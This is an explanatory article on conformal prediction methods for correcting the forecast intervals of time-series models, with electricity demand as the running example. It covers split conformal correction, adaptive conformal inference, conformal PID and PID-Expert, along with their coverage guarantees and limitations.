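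With m held-out cases, the forecaster sorts the scores and takes the one in position k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and 90% intervals, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 4 MW, both bounds of every new interval move outwards by 4 MW, so an interval of 500 to 560 MW becomes 496 to 564 MW. If the score is −3 MW, the bounds move inwards by 3 MW and the same interval becomes 503 to 557 MW. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) notes that the correction can shrink intervals that were too wide.

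*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) points out that the position k can't exceed m, which sets a minimum number of held-out cases. The minimum is nine for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only nine cases, the correction is the largest score, so one extreme outcome can set the width of every later interval.

### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

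1. Let q be the 90th smallest of the 99 held-out scores. The new outcome lies between L − q and U + q exactly when L − y and y − U are both at most q, which means its score is at most q.
2. Put the new score together with the other 99. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. That has probability 90/100, or 90%.

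Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. For other values of m, rounding k up puts the coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

The proof holds however the network produced L and U, whether by quantile regression, LUBE or the QD loss, as long as the held-out cases weren't used in training. A badly trained network still gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are wide.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the held-out samples the forecaster might have had. Across samples of 99 independent cases, the true coverage of later intervals has a standard deviation of three percentage points around 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is just under one point.

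Romano and colleagues tested the method on random splits of 11 regression datasets. Quantile networks covered 88.5% of outcomes without the correction and 90.05% with it. The corrected intervals were also 6% narrower, although the researchers used half the training data to measure the scores. This was partly because they could tune the quantile levels of the corrected networks for width and rely on the correction to restore coverage.

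### What a single shift leaves unrepaired

The correction adjusts every interval by the same amount, so it can fix average coverage without fixing coverage in particular conditions. In the two-regime example, the intervals with the lowest mean width already have 90% average coverage, so the required score is close to zero and the correction barely changes them. If a LUBE network's misses are concentrated in volatile periods, they will therefore still be concentrated there after the correction.

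The shift can even create this problem. Suppose a network's margins are 20% too small in both a calm and a volatile regime, so it covers 81% of outcomes in each. Adding 0.53 to each side restores 90% coverage on average, but coverage becomes 94% in the calm regime and 86% in the volatile one because the same addition is larger relative to the calm regime's narrower intervals. Dividing each score by the width of its interval, and multiplying the correction by the width of each new interval, would restore 90% in both. The proof still holds for these scaled scores, as long as the bounds never cross.

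The basic correction also doesn't control which side the misses fall on. A grid operator that cares about shortages can rank the scores for the two bounds separately, using the 95th smallest of 99 for each. Romano and colleagues proved that each bound then misses at most 5% of outcomes. In their tests, correcting the bounds separately made the networks' intervals 13% wider on average, with about the same coverage.

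### Trends, volatility and the order of the cases

Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, call exchangeability "hardly reasonable for time series". In a trending series, the newest case is the most likely to have an unusual score, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.

For example, suppose the average gap between the town's demand and its forecasts grows by 0.2 MW every hour. Over 99 held-out hours, the average error rises from 0 to 20 MW, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW around that average. The correction widens the margins from ±16.4 to about ±24.9 MW, but the next hour's demand is on average 20 MW above the forecast, so the corrected interval covers it only 69% of the time. If the forecaster keeps the same correction for another 100 hours, coverage falls to 7%.

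After volatility jumps, as it did in the gas prices that Schlueter and colleagues studied, scores from the calmer period also give far too small a correction.

Dependence between errors also breaks the premise, even in a series whose behaviour never changes. If large errors tend to follow large errors, shuffling the hours would produce a visibly different series. A long held-out record still gives about the right average coverage, because the share of scores below q stabilises as the record grows, but the exact guarantee no longer holds and the misses can cluster.

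### Rolling errors from an ensemble

One response is to keep replacing old errors with new ones. Xu and Xie's method, ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), does this without setting aside any data:

1. Train 20 to 50 models on random resamples of the training data.
2. For each training case, average the forecasts of only those models that did not train on it. With 50 models, about 18 qualify. The difference between the outcome and this average is an honest error, like one on held-out data.
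3. Forecast the next value with the ensemble, and add the two percentiles of the errors that contain 90% of them in the narrowest range.
4. When the outcome arrives, add its error to the list and drop the oldest.

The models are never retrained, so each new interval takes little computation. But the intervals adapt slowly when the list of errors is long. If the noise triples, a list of 99 errors needs about 50 new ones before coverage returns to 80%.

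Instead of exchangeability, Xu and Xie assume that the errors come from a stable distribution and are either independent or only briefly dependent, and that the ensemble's forecasts approach the best possible ones as the data grow. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore describes the coverage as approximate and asymptotic.

EnbPI's bound on the coverage error is very loose for series of ordinary length. For independent errors and T training cases, its first part is 12√(log(16T)/T), which is 118 percentage points at T = 1,000. Even with a perfect model, it takes about 950,000 cases to bring that part below five points. Xu and Xie call the bound a worst case, and in their simulations coverage stayed close to the 95% target with far fewer cases. The support for using EnbPI on a typical series therefore comes from tests rather than from the theorem.

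The ensemble can also go out of date. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) warns that if the series changes a lot, a short list of recent errors can still give valid coverage, but the intervals become inflated because the forecasts at their centre are poor. EnbPI also gives a calm hour and a volatile one intervals of the same width if they use the same list of errors, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes as a major weakness. Xu and Xie addressed this in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) by predicting the percentiles of the next error from the latest errors.

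EnbPI builds intervals around a point forecast, so it would replace a LUBE network's bounds rather than correct them. But a forecaster can keep the same kind of rolling list for the scores of any pair of bounds.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the scores alone and change which of them the forecaster uses. Their method replaces α with a working level αₜ that depends on past hits and misses:

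αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level has no net change when the intervals miss 10% of outcomes.

One miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.091. With 99 scores, the required position is 100 × 0.909, rounded up to 91, so the next interval uses the 91st smallest score instead of the 90th. Ten misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the interval uses the largest score. After an eleventh, the level is 0.001 and the required position is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the interval must be infinitely wide. An infinite interval always covers the outcome, and each hit raises the level by 0.001, so the forecaster issues nine infinite intervals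 before the level returns to 0.01.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the series. Once the level falls below zero, the intervals are infinite and can only hit, which pushes it back up. Once it rises above 1, they are empty and can only miss, which pushes it back down. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T,

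and since the two levels can't be far apart, the difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so the theorem guarantees coverage between 80.9% and 99.1%. This margin of ±9.1 points is about five times the ±1.9 points of chance variation that independent misses would produce. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes 9,100 steps, or just over a year of hourly forecasts.

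A larger step tightens the bound and lets the method react faster, but makes the widths vary more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their test on the daily volatility of stock prices, which gives a bound of 18 percentage points after 1,000 days. Actual coverage was much closer to the target than that, and over rolling 500-day periods it stayed within the range expected from independent misses. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper shows four stocks, picked from 12 because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but reports that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

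### Why long-run coverage isn't enough

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of forecasts. Useless intervals can satisfy it. For example, a forecaster who forever repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one empty interval will cover exactly 90% of outcomes. Over 100 days, this record would also pass both of Christoffersen's tests because the misses are evenly spread.

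The mean width reveals the trick unless the evaluator leaves the infinite intervals out of the average. Even if the software cuts them off at the town's observed range of 450 to 550 MW, the mean width is 90 MW, compared with 32.9 MW for the ordinary 90% intervals.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, forecast Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014 with 90% intervals. When they raised the adaptive method's step size from 0.005 to 0.1, coverage became very steady, but only because the method often issued infinite intervals. At that step size, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, which makes the next interval infinite.

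Misses can also cluster. The level can move only between −0.01 and 1.01, so over any T consecutive steps the miss rate is within 1.02/(0.01T) of the target. For one week of hourly forecasts, this bound permits a miss rate as high as 71%. Actual miss rates should be far lower, but a forecaster has to check this by calculating coverage week by week and hour by hour.

### Correctors based on control theory

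Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid most infinite intervals by adjusting the correction directly, in the units of the series, instead of adjusting the level. They treat this as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature, and call their method conformal PID, after the proportional, integral and derivative parts of a standard industrial controller.

The proportional part changes the correction q after every outcome:

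qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

With η = 2 MW and 90% intervals, each miss moves both bounds outwards by 1.8 MW and each hit moves them inwards by 0.2 MW. Eleven misses in a row add 19.8 MW to each side, whereas the adaptive level would have made the interval infinite. Each update is a gradient descent step on the pinball loss for the scores, so q follows their 90% quantile as it changes.

This part alone has a long-run guarantee if the scores are bounded. If they all lie within 50 MW of zero and q starts at zero, the miss rate after 1,000 steps is within (50 + 2)/(2 × 1,000), or 2.6 percentage points, of the target. The forecaster needs to know the 50 MW limit only to calculate this bound, not to run the method.

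The integral part grows steeply with the total number of excess misses so far, and becomes infinite if that total gets too large for the length of the record. This extends the guarantee to unbounded scores, but infinite intervals remain possible as a last resort. The derivative part is a second forecasting model that predicts the next score from past ones. If the errors follow a pattern, it can widen the intervals before the misses begin.

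The second model helped with half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. The main forecaster, a neural network, predicted a whole day at a time, so its errors varied predictably with the hour. The second model learned this daily pattern, and the intervals followed demand closely without becoming excessively wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that such large gains are likely only when the main forecaster is flawed. On the Amazon prices, where the errors had little pattern to learn, the second model sometimes made coverage and width less stable.

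Conformal PID also corrected the official four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Over ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official 80% intervals missed eight times. After conformal PID adjusted each bound separately, using past errors from all 50 states, they missed three times. Ten weeks in one state are a small sample, but only two misses were expected, so eight is a clear failure and three is not.

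*Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) extends the adaptive method by planning several steps ahead to keep intervals short, and it works with any forecaster. It reports much shorter intervals than the adaptive method when the forecaster's original intervals were poorly calibrated, and similar lengths otherwise.

### Combining hundreds of correctors

Conformal PID has several settings, which can't be chosen by coverage alone. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 versions on the same simulated forecasts. Each version covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but the mean interval width was 0.360 with the recommended settings and 0.348 for the narrowest version.

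Their method, PID-Expert, runs all 343 versions at once and uses a weighted average of their margins. After each outcome, every version receives a loss equal to its normalised width, plus a penalty λ if it missed. Versions with lower losses gain weight, and every version keeps a small minimum weight so that it can recover later. λ rises by 0.018 when the combined interval misses and falls by 0.002 when it covers the outcome, but never drops below zero. In the simulation, the combined intervals had a mean width of 0.352 and covered 90.3% of outcomes.

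Liu and colleagues then tested the method on a year of hourly bicycle hires in Washington, DC, and 100 days of electricity demand in Ordos, China, measured every 15 minutes. The table compares the method with conformal PID and with AgACI, which combines adaptive correctors with different step sizes. It shows interval scores divided by the average error of a simple forecast, and lower is better.

| Series and forecaster | Width relative to conformal PID | Score: conformal PID | Score: PID-Expert | Score: AgACI |
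|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, random walk | −4.8% | 6.09 | 6.03 | 5.91 |
| Bicycles, exponential smoothing | −5.5% | 4.76 | 4.65 | 4.59 |
| Bicycles, neural network | −6.4% | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| Bicycles, average of six models | −6.6% | 3.65 | 3.57 | 3.58 |
| Electricity, random walk | −1.7% | 4.88 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Electricity, exponential smoothing | −3.3% | 3.53 | 3.45 | 3.44 |
| Electricity, neural network | −2.2% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
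| Electricity, average of six models | −3.3% | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

PID-Expert's coverage was between 89.6% and 90.1% in all eight cases, and its intervals were always narrower than those of conformal PID. But its interval scores improved by only 1% to 2.4%, so on the bicycle data larger or more frequent misses offset much of the benefit of narrower intervals. AgACI scored slightly better than PID-Expert in five cases and slightly worse in two.

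The choice of forecaster made much more difference. On the bicycle data, replacing the random walk with the neural network cut the score by more than half under every corrector.

PID-Expert did clearly better than AgACI in simulations with abrupt changes, with intervals 6% narrower and a score 5% lower. But its coverage over the worst 500 steps averaged 87.3%, below the 88.8% of conformal PID. PID-Expert's guarantee limits only the long-run miss rate, and only if misses become rare enough whenever the penalty λ is high. The method also handles only one-step forecasts with equal margins on both sides, so it would need changes to correct two separately trained bounds.

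### Corrections for LUBE and QD bounds

No published study appears to have applied any of these corrections to LUBE or QD intervals on a time series. Romano and colleagues listed the QD method among those their correction could be applied to, but tested only quantile networks and quantile forests. This may be partly because researchers treat conformal prediction and interval losses as alternatives. Besher and colleagues place the two in separate branches of their survey, and Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, discusses both in a chapter on regression.

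Two methods come close. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) trains a network to make the correction, with a loss that combines the pinball loss, a coverage term and a penalty on the width of intervals that cover their outcomes. The width penalty resembles the captured width in the QD loss. *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (2026) corrects a pair of bounds on a series, but the bounds come from a form of quantile regression. To forecast h steps ahead, it first forecasts the last h observed values from the earlier data and uses those errors to set the correction. The correction for a 24-step forecast therefore relies on 24 errors from a single forecast origin, and it will be too small if the earlier forecast happened to be unusually accurate.

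The gas-price study would be a good test of a correction to QD bounds, because the feedforward QD network's intervals were far too wide after the shock. Adaptive conformal inference would have narrowed them, but slowly. With a step of 0.01, the working level could have risen from 0.1 to at most 0.16 over the 60 test days, so most of the narrowing would have had to come from replacing old scores with new ones.
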